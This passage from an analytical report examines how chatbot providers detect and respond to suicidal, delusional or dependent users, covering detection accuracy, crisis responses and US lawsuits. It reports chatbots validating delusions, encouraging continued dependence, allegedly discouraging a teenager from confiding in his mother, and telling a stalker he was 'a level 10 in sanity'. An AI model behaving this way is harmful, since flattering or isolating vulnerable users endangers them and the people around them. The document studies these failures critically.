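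On these numbers, a flag that is right 12% of the time justifies only the banner. A flag that is right 57% of the time would justify telling the relative, but not closing the account. If closing the account would leave a suicidal user worse off, C2 is negative and no probability is high enough to justify closing it.

Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that doctors who define a disease by the outcome they want to prevent will count the same risk twice. A chatbot provider applying the rule could make this mistake by confusing a user's present distress with their risk of dying later. If p is the probability that a user is suicidal now, the chance that they will die without help belongs in C2. A provider that also used the tiny chance of death as p would almost never act.

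C1 and C2 should measure harm to users and the people around them. Under a duty that punishes only missed cases, a provider would instead treat C2 as large and C1 as near zero, so it would lower its threshold for every response, including the harsh ones.

### Suicide prediction in medicine

Doctors have tried for decades to identify the patients most likely to die by suicide, with poor results. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies of algorithms that mostly used health records. The algorithms correctly rated 91% to 95% of patients who did not go on to harm themselves or die by suicide as low risk. But in studies that followed whole groups of patients, they also gave that rating to more than half of those who did. The pooled positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who went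 on to have the predicted outcome, was 6% for suicide and 16% to 17% for self-harm that led to hospital treatment. An earlier review, *Meta-analysis of the strength of exploratory suicide prediction models*, found an even lower value for suicide, estimating that 34 of every 35 predictions were false positives.

Individual studies often report much higher positive predictive values (PPVs). *The use of machine learning on administrative and survey data*, a review that also covered suicidal thoughts, found an average PPV of 41% across the 46 studies that reported one, with a range from 2% to 100%. Base rates probably explain much of that spread. Spittal and colleagues note that some researchers test their algorithms on samples in which half the people are known cases, which makes a high PPV easy to achieve. They also calculated that a fairly typical algorithm's PPV for suicide within a year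 would be 0.1% in the general population and 17% among people recently discharged from hospital after self-harm.

A chatbot classifier has an easier task than the medical algorithms, which use records of past treatment to predict an event months away. It only has to recognise what someone is saying now. But families sue over deaths, and software that recognises distress still can't reliably identify who will die. Most of the 1.5 million people in the example would survive the year whatever the provider did.

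Spittal and colleagues conclude that hospitals shouldn't use these algorithms to screen patients or to decide who gets treatment. They recommend assessing the needs of everyone who comes in after self-harm. A chatbot provider could likewise train its model to respond well to anyone who mentions suicide, which wouldn't require a threshold for sorting users into high and low risk.

### Who is flagged wrongly

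Accuracy can also differ between groups, though the evidence is mixed and comes from medical records rather than chats. *Evaluating model generalizability for suicide attempt risk prediction* found that models had lower sensitivity and positive predictive value for Black patients than for white patients, and did worse for Hispanic patients on every measure. In some tests the models identified none of the Black patients who had attempted suicide, but one test group contained only one such patient and another contained twelve. *Machine Learning Model for Predicting Suicide Risks*, which covers patients with post-traumatic stress disorder who took opioids, found similar error rates for Black and white patients.

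In *Performance of Machine Learning Suicide Risk Models in an American Indian Population*, Haroz, Rebman and colleagues (2024) tested two existing models on 16,835 adults. If the first model compared a patient who attempted suicide within 90 days with one who didn't, it would rate the former as riskier 81% of the time. The second would do so 68% of the time, barely better than existing screening (66%). A provider therefore can't assume that a detector will or won't work equally well for everyone, and has to test it on each group with enough real cases to measure its accuracy. Whether unequal errors make a duty unfair is a moral question, discussed later under equal access.

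### Age prediction in ChatGPT

OpenAI already sorts its users by a trait it can't observe directly. Since January 2026, ChatGPT has estimated whether each user is under 18. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) says the signals include how long the account has existed, when the user is active and the age they gave. *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also from OpenAI, adds the general topics they discuss. Since August, OpenAI has automatically placed anyone it estimates to be a minor in a restricted version, described in its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026).

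When the system is unsure, it applies the restrictions. The threshold rule partly supports this, because an adult wrongly classified as a teenager keeps the account and loses only some content, such as graphic violence and sexual role play. But this default also puts more adults in teen mode. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported complaints from several of them and suggested that new accounts, late-night use and questions on teenage subjects might be causing the errors.

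An adult can appeal by sending an outside company a live selfie or a photo of an identity document, depending on the country. The company deletes these within seven days, and OpenAI receives only the result and age information such as a date of birth. TechRadar quotes one Reddit user who would cancel their subscription if asked for a selfie, and another who complained that the system forces people to upload selfies.

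The selfie check also makes errors. Persona, which runs the check, reports that its age estimates for people aged 18 to 24 are off by 2.3 years on average, and recommends a safety margin of 2.5 to 3 years. With that margin, many 19-year-olds would fail the check and need a document, and they are among the adults the system is most likely to mistake for minors. NIST, the American standards agency, found that such software was almost always less accurate on women's faces and that its accuracy also varied with image quality and region of birth.

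OpenAI says its age prediction is "not perfect" but publishes no error rates. The only figure comes from a Wall Street Journal report, summarised in Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. At one point the system was misclassifying as adults about 12% of the roughly 100 million minors who used ChatGPT each week, or some 12 million. OpenAI replied that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system could be foolproof. The harm from this error depends on what ChatGPT allows adults to do. It would have risen sharply with the planned erotic "adult mode", which OpenAI postponed indefinitely in March, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*.

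In October the Youth AI Safety Institute reported that its testers had registered ChatGPT accounts as adults and then told ChatGPT that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this, but none of the accounts switched to teen mode over many days of testing.

Predicting age should be easier than detecting delusions. About one user in ten is a minor, so the base rate is close to the one in the bar example. Age is also a definite fact that users can prove with a passport. A user whom a classifier wrongly marks as delusional has no such document, and disputing the decision may look like another symptom.

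### Repeated flags and human review

A second flag can make a weak signal much stronger. The odds that a user is vulnerable are the probability that they are divided by the probability that they aren't. Each flag multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity / (1 − specificity). For the detector in the example, this is 0.9 / 0.01, or 90. The odds start at about 1 to 666, and one flag raises them to about 0.135 to 1, which is the 12% in the table. A second, independent flag would raise them to about 12 to 1, or 92%. But a provider that waits for two flags catches only 81% of real cases instead of 90%.

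This works only if the errors are independent, and often they aren't. Suppose the 10 million false positives are mostly people writing dark fiction, and the next day the detector again flags nine in ten of them, along with nine in ten of the truly suicidal users. The second flag is equally likely in both groups, so the probability that a flagged user is suicidal stays at 12%, and it would still be 12% after a tenth flag. The complaint against Google alleges 38 flags on Jonathan Gavalas's account. Those flags would be strong evidence if they came from different kinds of statement on different days, but much weaker evidence if one continuing story had triggered them all.

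Waiting for a pattern also delays help. The Youth AI Safety Institute's testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new teen accounts linked to parent accounts, and no parent received an alert. Only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations triggered alerts. If the system requires a history, it probably avoids many false alarms, but it would miss a teenager who says something alarming on the first day.

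Running the same software several times has a more limited benefit. Stamatis and colleagues had a language model judge each Ash conversation four times. In September 2025, one positive result was enough to flag a conversation, and clinicians found no sign of suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 84% of the flagged conversations they reviewed. In December, the system required three positive results, and that share fell to 49%. The clinicians saw only conversations that Ash's separate safety classifier had missed, and the two months may have differed in other ways, but the drop makes sense because repetition filters out random variation in the model's judgement.

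Running a safety classifier repeatedly can't correct for cases it consistently misses. One Ash user had explained a private code in which shapes and colours stood for self-harm and degrees of danger. When the user later wrote only in the code, the classifier didn't flag the messages, and more runs would presumably have missed them too.

Human reviewers can correct some of these errors because they have knowledge the classifier lacks. If reviewers confirmed 90% of the true cases and cleared 95% of the false ones, the share of correct flags would rise from 12% to about 71%. But reviewing 11 million flags a week at five minutes each would take about 24,000 full-time reviewers, so a provider could send them only the highest-scoring flags.

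Reviewers are also least reliable on borderline cases, where the software most depends on them. Ash's clinicians agreed with each other 97% of the time. In *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions* (2026), 50 adults without special training read difficult conversations and judged whether the user was a minor. They were right 73% of the time overall, but only 55% of the time on borderline cases, which is little better than chance. Judging age differs from judging distress, but the difficulty is similar because a reviewer who reads the same ambiguous text as the classifier will tend to make the same mistakes.

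New evidence helps a chatbot more than rereading the old evidence, and the easiest way to get it is to ask the user. A novelist can say that the speech belongs to a character, and someone in danger may say so when asked directly. Some people will lie, and a delusional user may sincerely deny that anything is wrong. But a question does almost no harm to a user who is fine, so under the threshold rule a provider can justify asking it on a very weak signal.

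## What providers do once a user is flagged, and whether it helps

Once software has flagged a user, the provider can do anything from rewording the next reply to calling the police. The threshold rule requires more certainty for more drastic responses. There is little evidence on whether any of these responses help, because most studies check whether the software behaved as intended and very few track what happens to the user afterwards.

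### Changing the reply

In the lightest response, which the user may not notice, the assistant slows down, asks whether the user is safe, declines to confirm a delusion or suggests talking to a friend. OpenAI worked on such replies with more than 170 mental health experts. Outsiders got a chance to test them when OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers on 18 August 2026, because testers had sent the same messages to teenagers' accounts a few weeks earlier.

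*ChatGPT for Teens* is a report by Common Sense Media, the organisation behind the Youth AI Safety Institute, whose tests of age prediction and parental alerts appeared earlier. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists picked out 201 messages that called for a crisis resource, and testers sent them to accounts registered to 13-year-olds before and after the launch.

The new replies were about half as long, and the clinicians who reviewed them found much of the content to be sound. When a tester posed as a girl with an eating disorder, ChatGPT refused to name a minimum number of calories and repeatedly told her to talk to her mother and see a doctor. The share of replies that encouraged the user to involve a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%.

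However, ChatGPT asked far fewer questions after the launch. Nearly every earlier reply to these messages contained one, such as whether the user felt faint right now, compared with only 13% of later replies. Without the user's answers, the provider has to guess what to do next. The replies also became harder to read, rising from about an eighth-grade level to nearly tenth grade.

A provider can also have another model check the chatbot's replies. *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions* (2025) describes SHIELD, a supervising model that looks for patterns such as over-attachment, manipulation and encouragement to withdraw from other people. In tests with five language models on 100 invented conversations, SHIELD cut the share of concerning replies from 10–16% to 3–8%. It left 95% of appropriate replies alone but caught only 59% of the bad ones.

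*EmoAgent* (2025) tested character chatbots on simulated patients, who answered standard psychiatric questionnaires before and after the conversations. The patients got worse in just over a third of the simulations, and less often when a supervising program fed corrections to the chatbot. Both trials suggest that supervision changes what a chatbot writes. But neither involved real users, and a language model's answers to a depression questionnaire are only predictions of how a patient would answer.

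### Crisis-line notices

A crisis notice gives the user a helpline number, in a banner or in the reply itself. ChatGPT and Claude both use them, but not always where clinicians would. After ChatGPT's teen version launched, the share of replies naming a crisis line fell from 33% to 23% across the 201 messages. It fell from 88% to 77% for suicide and self-harm, from 64% to 32% for psychosis, and from 63% to 3% for depression. ChatGPT also offered a crisis resource in reply to 27 of 30 messages about ADHD, none of which needed one.

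The fall in crisis-line notices overstates the problem, because replies can also refer users to doctors and other professionals. Counting those referrals, 74% of replies offered help, down from 77%, and the figure for suicide and self-harm stayed at 88%. Common Sense Media also acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, in which case the teen settings may not have caused the fall. Even so, about one in four replies offered no crisis resource to an apparent 13-year-old who needed one.

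An earlier Common Sense Media test of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI similarly found that companies had concentrated on suicide prevention and that their chatbots failed systematically on other conditions, including mania and psychosis.

People who are shown a crisis line may not call it. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention Platform*, Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock (2019) studied users of Koko, a mental health app, whose posts a classifier had flagged as signs of a crisis. Only 22% said they were very likely to use the crisis services the app suggested. The most common reasons for not using them were that users just wanted to chat or that their thoughts were too intense.

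The researchers randomly assigned some of these users to a short automated exchange about what was discouraging them from using crisis services. A few hours later, that group reported 23% higher use of those services. The estimate is shaky because it relies on self-reports and only 41% of participants answered the follow-up. The trial also can't show the referral's own effect, because both groups could see it. But it suggests that a chatbot should follow the helpline number with a conversation about calling, which a banner can't do.

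Some critics think notices can do harm. Techdirt's *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide* quotes Professor Jess Miers and her student Ray Yeh, who argue that pushing a crisis line at the first mention of distress can cause shame, deepen hopelessness, and frustrate people who already know the number and came to the chatbot for something else. They point to Question, Persuade, Refer, a suicide prevention programme that builds trust before offering a referral.

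This argument is plausible, and the Koko users who just wanted to chat fit it well. But it is mainly about timing, since Techdirt accepts that people in acute crisis need professional help. Unnecessary notices may also teach users to skip the necessary ones. If so, a banner does more harm than the slight annoyance assumed in the threshold example, and a provider should be somewhat slower to show it.

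### Breaks, cautious models and blocked features

ChatGPT sometimes suggests a break after long use. In nearly 2,000 messages to the teen version, Common Sense Media's testers saw two reminders, each in a single chat of more than 150 messages. They saw none in three-hour sessions with close to 400 messages spread over several chats. The length of a single chat appears to trigger the reminder, so a dependent user who keeps opening new chats might never see it. Parents can also set Quiet Hours, which block the app completely, but a teenager can get around them by changing the device's time zone.

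Even a well-timed reminder would be easy to dismiss. In the Norwegian gambling trial, a letter about losses had much less effect than a phone call, which is some reason to expect only modest results from reminders.

Other parts of the product may also undermine the reminder. When a tester wrote that friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me." When asked to talk all night, it agreed and added a note about sleep. When a tester played someone who had not slept for four days and was hearing voices, a pop-up asked which of two responses the user preferred. A provider could remove these invitations and interruptions for flagged users, following the example of the British gambling rules.

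Routing moves a flagged user's conversation to a different model. In September 2025 OpenAI began switching some conversations that show acute distress from whichever model the user had chosen to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before it answers. Some users protested, as discussed later under paternalism. The best evidence for routing is indirect. *Lost in Delusion* found that some models validated delusions far more often than others, so switching a user to a model that does so less often could matter a great deal.

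When a provider routes a flagged user to a different model, the new model takes over a transcript in which the old one may have agreed with the user for weeks. In Anthropic's test of such handovers, its newer models usually failed to change course. Routing would probably work better if the provider also started a new chat.

Starting a new chat helps less if the system carries over memory from the old one. Memory can bring a delusion or an invented personality into the next conversation, so switching it off seems sensible for a user who believes the chatbot is a trapped spirit, but it is a bad idea for someone who mentioned a suicide plan yesterday, because the model's responses should take that plan into account.

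One of Common Sense Media's testers described voices, secret messages and three days without sleep, then claimed to have been joking and asked ChatGPT to forget the conversation. ChatGPT replied that it had removed the disclosures from memory, but it also recommended speaking to an adult. OpenAI already stores safety summaries separately from ordinary memory, so in principle it could delete what a user asks ChatGPT to forget and still keep the safety warning.

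Providers can also block role play. ChatGPT for Teens refused every explicitly romantic or sexual role play the testers proposed. It was less consistent about violence, and once said it wouldn't act out a scene with a person threatening self-harm, then began narrating it in the next sentence. It turned down "I want to kiss you" but answered "Are you cheating on me?" in the role of a partner. Software can block a topic fairly easily, but a dependent user's problem is usually the relationship with the assistant, which can continue through questions about the gym or new clothes.

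### The case against cutting a user off

In *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, Ni and Yang (2025) coin the term "abrupt refusal secondary harm" for the harm that a sudden refusal might cause. They have in mind a user who has confided in a chatbot for some time, then mentions self-harm and gets a scripted message that the conversation cannot continue. Such a user may feel rejected or ashamed and become less willing to ask anyone for help.

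Ni and Yang base their argument on a comparison with psychotherapy, where ending treatment suddenly and without preparation counts as abandonment. They accept that talking to a chatbot isn't therapy, but they think the user's trust can be similar enough for the loss to hurt in the same way. They state that their paper is conceptual. Its direct evidence is users' descriptions, including a post on the social network RedNote by someone who had a conversation interrupted by a safety warning. These descriptions show that some people feel hurt, but not how many, how badly or for how long.

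Ni and Yang propose a gradual alternative in which the chatbot would explain its limits before any crisis. If a safety rule applied, the chatbot would keep talking, acknowledge the distress, explain the rule in plain words and offer two to four safe options, such as doing a calming exercise, messaging a friend or calling a helpline. It would then help the user plan the next step and make clear that the limit was not their fault.

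Most of this would suit a suicidal user, but some of the suggested wording would be a mistake with a delusional or dependent one. In one sample line, the chatbot proposes a step "within what's safe for both of us", and in another it looks forward to building on the user's progress when they return. Such wording would encourage the belief of someone who already thinks of the chatbot as a partner with needs of its own.

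The main evidence that continued conversation can help comes from a survey by Maples and colleagues (2024), *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*. They asked 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion chatbot, about their loneliness, social support and use of the app. Thirty students (3%) said that Replika had stopped their suicidal thoughts.

Those thirty answers deserve weight, because closing any of these people's accounts might have been a disaster. But the survey covered only users, so it missed anyone who had left because Replika upset them. The students were judging their own past, and there was no comparison group to show how many would have recovered anyway. Nobody in the study was cut off, so it can't measure the effect of refusing service.

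Techdirt also cites a survey of people aged 12 to 21 in which 13% had used chatbots for mental health advice, and more than 92% of those found it helpful. This is encouraging for ordinary worries, but it is weak evidence about delusions, because a user whose chatbot wrongly confirms that he has discovered new physics would probably also call it helpful.

### The case for hanging up

In *Why AI should be able to "hang up" on you* (MIT Technology Review, 2025), James O'Donnell argued that chatbots should be able to end conversations. They will talk for as long as the user likes, which he thinks is part of what makes them dangerous to people in a delusional spiral. Companies prefer to redirect such conversations, but users can easily get around this, and a chatbot can redirect a user and still engage in hours of harmful talk. The family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, alleges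 in a lawsuit that ChatGPT gave him crisis resources but also discouraged him from talking to his mother.

The way delusions grow in conversation supports his view. Stanford HAI, an AI institute, attributes the escalation partly to a lack of the pushback a friend or therapist would give. If the model can't push back, ending the conversation is the only way left to break the pattern.

O'Donnell concedes that suddenly ending a conversation can be dangerous when the user has formed an extreme bond, a warning he quotes from Giada Pistilli, an ethicist at the AI company Hugging Face. She suggests ending a conversation when the model is urging the user to shun other people or when it detects delusional themes. Companies would also have to decide how long to block the user.

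Anthropic has built the feature a provider would need to end a chat with a vulnerable user, but for a different purpose. *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) explains that the company acted mainly out of concern for the possible welfare of the model, which had shown apparent distress when users persisted with abuse or harmful requests. Claude may end a chat only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect the conversation have failed, or when the user asks it to.

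The exception described earlier, for users at imminent risk of harming themselves or others, is sound for the reasons Ni and Yang give. But the rule doesn't help a polite, elated man who is convinced that he and Claude are saving the world. He isn't abusive, so Claude has no grounds to stop, and he may not be at imminent risk either.

Ending a chat under this rule is also quite mild, because the user can immediately open another or edit an earlier message and continue from there. It would not work as a punishment, but it might be quite useful for someone in a delusional spiral, who would lose the long transcript of the assistant agreeing with them and could still talk to the assistant. A provider could test this by ending some of these chats at random, starting new ones with a cautious model, and comparing what users wrote over the following weeks.

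### Suspending the account or telling someone

Suspension makes the most sense when someone is using the chatbot against another person. In April 2026, for example, a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account locked, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). Suspending a suicidal user's account has all the drawbacks of ending a conversation, lasts longer, and leaves the provider unable to see whether the user is getting worse.

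Telling a relative or friend can bring in human help that the chatbot can't provide. An adult can use ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature, introduced in May 2026, to nominate one other adult, who has a week to accept. If the software later detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to raise the subject with them first. Trained reviewers then look at the case, aiming to finish within an hour. If they share the concern, the contact receives a short message that explains that self-harm came up and asks them to check in. The message doesn't quote the chat.

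The design addresses several objections, because the user chose the contact while well, gets a chance to speak first, and keeps the details private. OpenAI cites expert guidance that social connection protects against suicide. That is a good reason to try the feature, but it doesn't show that an automated message produces the connection.

The people who most need a nominated contact may be the least likely to have one. An isolated user may have nobody to nominate, and someone who believes their family is plotting against them can remove the contact in the settings. OpenAI built the feature for cases of self-harm, so a manic user who feels wonderful wouldn't trigger it.

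Parents of teenagers get similar alerts, which have been slow and rare in tests. Before the teen version launched, Common Sense Media's testers used one linked account to send 541 messages that warranted a crisis resource. The parent's account received two alerts, one three hours and the other three days after the first crisis-level message. After the launch, 251 such messages from another account also produced two alerts, each within an hour of testing on the topic. Two prompt alerts may be enough, since a parent needs to learn of the danger only once. But neither of the later alerts gave the time of the conversation, so a parent couldn't tell how urgent it was.

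The failures on new accounts, described earlier, are harder to interpret. OpenAI told Common Sense Media that alerts don't work until parent and teen accounts have been linked for about three hours, and some of the test accounts were newer than that. Others were older but still produced no alerts. In some mental health apps designed for teenagers, explicit disclosures led to a phone call to a parent within 15 minutes.

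### Tumbler Ridge and the decision to tell the police

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a resident of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The software scans for misuse, including furthering violence, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). Human reviewers then considered whether the account broke OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. They closed the account but did not call the police because they found no credible and imminent planning, which was OpenAI's threshold for a referral.

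On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar killed eight people, including five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then died by suicide. After the police released Van Rootselaar's name, OpenAI found a second ChatGPT account that its system for catching banned users had missed.

The suspension achieved little because it didn't keep Van Rootselaar off ChatGPT, and nobody outside OpenAI learned of the concern. If a provider closes an account because its owner may be planning violence, it needs a strong reason not to tell someone who can check on that person. It may have one, because people who write violent fiction or vent their anger also break usage rules, and few of them are dangerous.

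A report to the police might have changed nothing, as in the *Tarasoff* case. Outsiders also can't easily judge the decision of June 2025 without seeing the conversations. British Columbia's attorney general said that OpenAI had refused to hand over the chat history, according to Weichel's *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (2026), published when the province sued the company in California. *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that the company is contesting in court an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents, including details of the shooter's interactions with ChatGPT.

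OpenAI has changed its referral rules. Sixteen days after the shooting, O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that reviewers no longer need to find a target, a means and a time in the conversation before they refer a case. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would have referred the account under these criteria. The company also promised a direct point of contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the thresholds its software uses to flag violence.

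Some of the work on the criteria had begun months before the letter. A looser threshold helps only with accounts that reviewers see after the change, unless the company also rechecks accounts it has already closed. In the letter, the company does not promise to recheck them or estimate how many more harmless people the police will now visit.

Canada's Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, which the government introduced in June 2026, puts more emphasis on crisis services. According to DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026), a chatbot would have to interrupt at once when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to harm themselves or seriously injure someone else. It would then have to direct the user to a crisis service where a person is available at that moment.

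DLA Piper says this is almost certainly a response to Tumbler Ridge, but describes no duty to tell the police. Companies would instead have to publish their safety policies and statistics. Requiring a live person is an improvement on a number that may go unanswered, but someone planning to kill others is unlikely to call a helpline. Pressure to go further grew in September, when media reports suggested that ChatGPT had coached the shooter and the prime minister promised that Parliament would act (Karadeglija, 2026, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*). In early December a parliamentary committee was still considering the bill (MediaPolicy.ca, 2026, *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*).

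### Which response suits which user

No trial has settled these choices, so the table rests partly on the evidence above and partly on judgement.

| The user's situation | Start with | If the danger continues | Avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Acute crisis** | Asking about safety and helping the user reach a live person | An alert to a trusted contact or parent | Ending the chat or closing the account |
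| **Delusion or mania** | A more cautious model in a fresh chat, without the old personality | Ending chats that return to the belief, and an alert if the user agreed to one | Exploring the belief with enthusiasm |
| **Dependence** | Removing invitations to keep talking, and counting time across all chats | Limits that tighten gradually, with warning | A sudden cut-off |
| **Threat to someone else** | Refusing to help, followed by urgent human review | Suspension together with a report to the police | Suspension without telling anyone |

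For someone in acute crisis, the time until another person arrives matters most. The chatbot can help during that time by asking what makes calling a helpline difficult, which seemed to work on Koko. It doesn't have to be a good therapist to do this, but it must refuse to give information that would make a suicide attempt easier.

Delusion calls for the opposite emphasis, because more conversation may make the user worse. The provider should end the chat if the cautious model has begun to agree with the delusion. If the model is still challenging it, the user is at least hearing some disagreement, possibly for the first time in weeks.

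Dependence is rarely an emergency, so the provider can afford to go slowly and start by changing its own product.

When a user seems both delusional and suicidal, preventing death should take priority. Suppose a man believes his chatbot is alive and writes that he will join it tonight. Ending the chat might be right if he were only delusional, but because he may be planning suicide, the provider should keep him talking with a model that won't endorse the plan and get a person to him.

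## Whether courts recognise a duty under existing law

American courts have not settled whether a chatbot provider owes a duty of care to a visibly vulnerable user, or to people whom that user might hurt. One federal judge has let a case proceed on the basis that there was a duty, but no court appears to have held a provider liable after a trial. Claimants rely on much older rules, which developed in cases about things like lent cars and hospital patients.

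### Six legal routes

The suits use five established kinds of claim, and the legal scholar Anat Lior has proposed a sixth, modelled on *Tarasoff*. They differ mainly in how much the provider must have known about the individual user.

| Route | What the provider must have known | What it must do | Is it a duty to stop serving a particular person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Negligence** | That harm was foreseeable | Take reasonable care | Only if stopping was the reasonable precaution |
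| **Defective design** | Nothing, under strict liability | Make the product safer for everyone | No |
| **Failure to warn** | The product's risks, or enough that it should have known them | Warn users, or parents | No |
| **Negligent undertaking** | That it had taken on a protective task | Do the task carefully | Only if that was the task |
| **Negligent entrustment** | That this user was likely to misuse the product, or enough that it should have known | Withhold the product | Yes |
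| **Duty to protect (*Tarasoff*)** | That this user was seriously dangerous, or enough that it should have known | Protect the likely victim, often by a warning | Sometimes |

Negligence is the broadest basis for a claim. The claimant must prove that the provider owed a duty, failed to take reasonable care and caused the harm. Duty is often difficult to prove, because someone who watches another person come to harm usually has no duty to protect them. Claimants therefore try to show that the provider helped create the danger, or that it had a special relationship with the user, like a hospital's with a patient. Sycophancy matters legally partly because a company whose model strengthened a user's delusion can't easily claim to have been a bystander.

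Strict liability makes the seller of a defective product liable even if it was careful. That helps claimants, but the usual remedy is a safer product for everyone. A failure-to-warn claim is also a poor basis for a duty to refuse service. A warning may help a parent decide whether to allow an app, but a man who believes he has made a great discovery is unlikely to think a notice about delusions applies to him.

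A company that had no duty to help can acquire one by starting to help. Lawyers call this negligent undertaking, and Calvert's claim over William Hill's broken promise was similar. A drawback of the rule is that a cautious company can avoid such claims by promising nothing.

Negligent entrustment comes closest to a duty to stop serving a particular person. The textbook example is lending a car to a friend who is obviously drunk. The lender is negligent in handing over the car, so complying with the duty means refusing to lend it. But the rule developed around physical things, and a provider could object that it offers a service and hands nothing over. A claimant could reply that this strengthens the case, because a provider such as OpenAI can lock an account at any time, while a lender can't take back a car that is already on the road.

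### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, started using Character.AI in April 2023. He became deeply attached to a chatbot that played a character from *Game of Thrones*. He spent more time alone and left his basketball team. His parents sent him to a therapist, who didn't know about the app. He died by suicide in February 2024, and his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, its two founders and Google.

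The main ruling on duty so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. The defendants had asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case, so she had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true and decide whether they would support a legal claim. She did not decide whether the chatbot caused Sewell's death.

Garcia argued that the company had a special relationship with her son, Sewell. In Florida, a defendant who takes custody of someone, as a hospital does, can take on a duty to prevent that person's suicide. Garcia conceded that the company never had physical custody of Sewell, and Conway noted that she had cited no authority for basing the duty on the company's control over the app instead.

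Conway found a duty on other grounds. Under Florida law, anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk to others must take precautions if they can control the risk. Garcia had alleged that the defendants knew the risks. Google employees, for instance, had warned that people might read too much meaning into a model's text. Conway held that the defendants had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app to the public, and that they could control that risk.

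A company owes this duty once it releases its product, regardless of what any user tells it. It might meet the duty by checking ages or making its characters less lifelike. Conway did not hold that Character Technologies had to notice Sewell's distress or close his account, so the ruling only weakly supports a duty to refuse service. The ruling also applied Florida law, which doesn't bind the California judges hearing most of the ChatGPT cases.

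The defendants also argued that product liability didn't apply because Character.AI was a service. Conway treated it as a product to the extent that the claims concerned defects in the app rather than ideas expressed in it. The alleged defects included the lack of an age check or a way to report problems, and characters with human mannerisms such as stuttering.

Her distinction works well for a missing age check. It is harder to apply to sycophancy, which results from how a company trains its model but appears only in the model's words. The lack of a feature to end or redirect dangerous conversations probably counts as design, so claimants have reason to focus on what the software failed to do.

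Conway let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech, comparing it to a beer seller whom the US Supreme Court had allowed to assert the rights of young male customers. But she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, because the defendants had compared it to video games and social media without explaining why words assembled by a language model are expressive.

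FIRE, a free speech organisation, calls this analysis cursory in its case summary, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. In Tech Justice Law's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), Garcia's lawyers defend the result, arguing that the output isn't protected because it has no human intention behind it. That argument seems incomplete, because users may have an interest in reading something even if no person meant it.

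Conway dismissed only the claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress. Google strongly disagreed with the ruling, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* (2025), and Garcia's own lawyer acknowledged that the court had not decided the case. A post on Eric Goldman's blog, *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, suggested that early victories like this one might give claimants false hope. Court filings in January 2026 showed that the companies had agreed to settle with Garcia, so no jury tested her allegations.

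### *Doe v. OpenAI*

The clearest attempt to establish a duty to stop serving a particular person is a lawsuit by a woman, suing anonymously as Jane Doe, who says a ChatGPT user stalked her. Her lawyers, Edelson PC, filed the complaint, *Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), on 9 April. Doe didn't yet have the user's chat logs, so she relied on what he had sent her, including emails to OpenAI on which he had secretly copied her.

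The user was Doe's former boyfriend, a 53-year-old entrepreneur who had become convinced he had found a cure for sleep apnoea. Doe alleges that GPT-4o told him powerful forces were watching him, and that it rated him "a level 10 in sanity" when she urged him to get help. After they separated, he used ChatGPT to write dozens of reports that looked like psychological assessments of her. One gave him an integrity score of 96% and her 26%. He sent the reports to her family, friends and colleagues.

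On 28 August 2025, OpenAI told him it had found activity related to "Mass Casualty Weapons" and was closing his account. He appealed. OpenAI upheld the decision the same day, said it had reviewed the account carefully, and refused to consider further appeals. The next day it apologised, told him it had closed the account by mistake, and restored his access.

His paid subscription had not come back, so he complained to OpenAI's safety team, with a link to one of the reports on Doe, which gave her full name. The team advised him to check that he was logged into the right account. He answered that this was a matter of life or death and he was writing 215 scientific papers so fast that he had no time to read them. OpenAI then restored the subscription.

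Doe wrote to OpenAI herself on 13 November. She named him as her stalker, described the reports, said that ChatGPT was feeding his delusions, and asked for a permanent ban. A support employee replied the next day that her report was "extremely serious and troubling" and that the company was reviewing it, but Doe says she heard nothing more.

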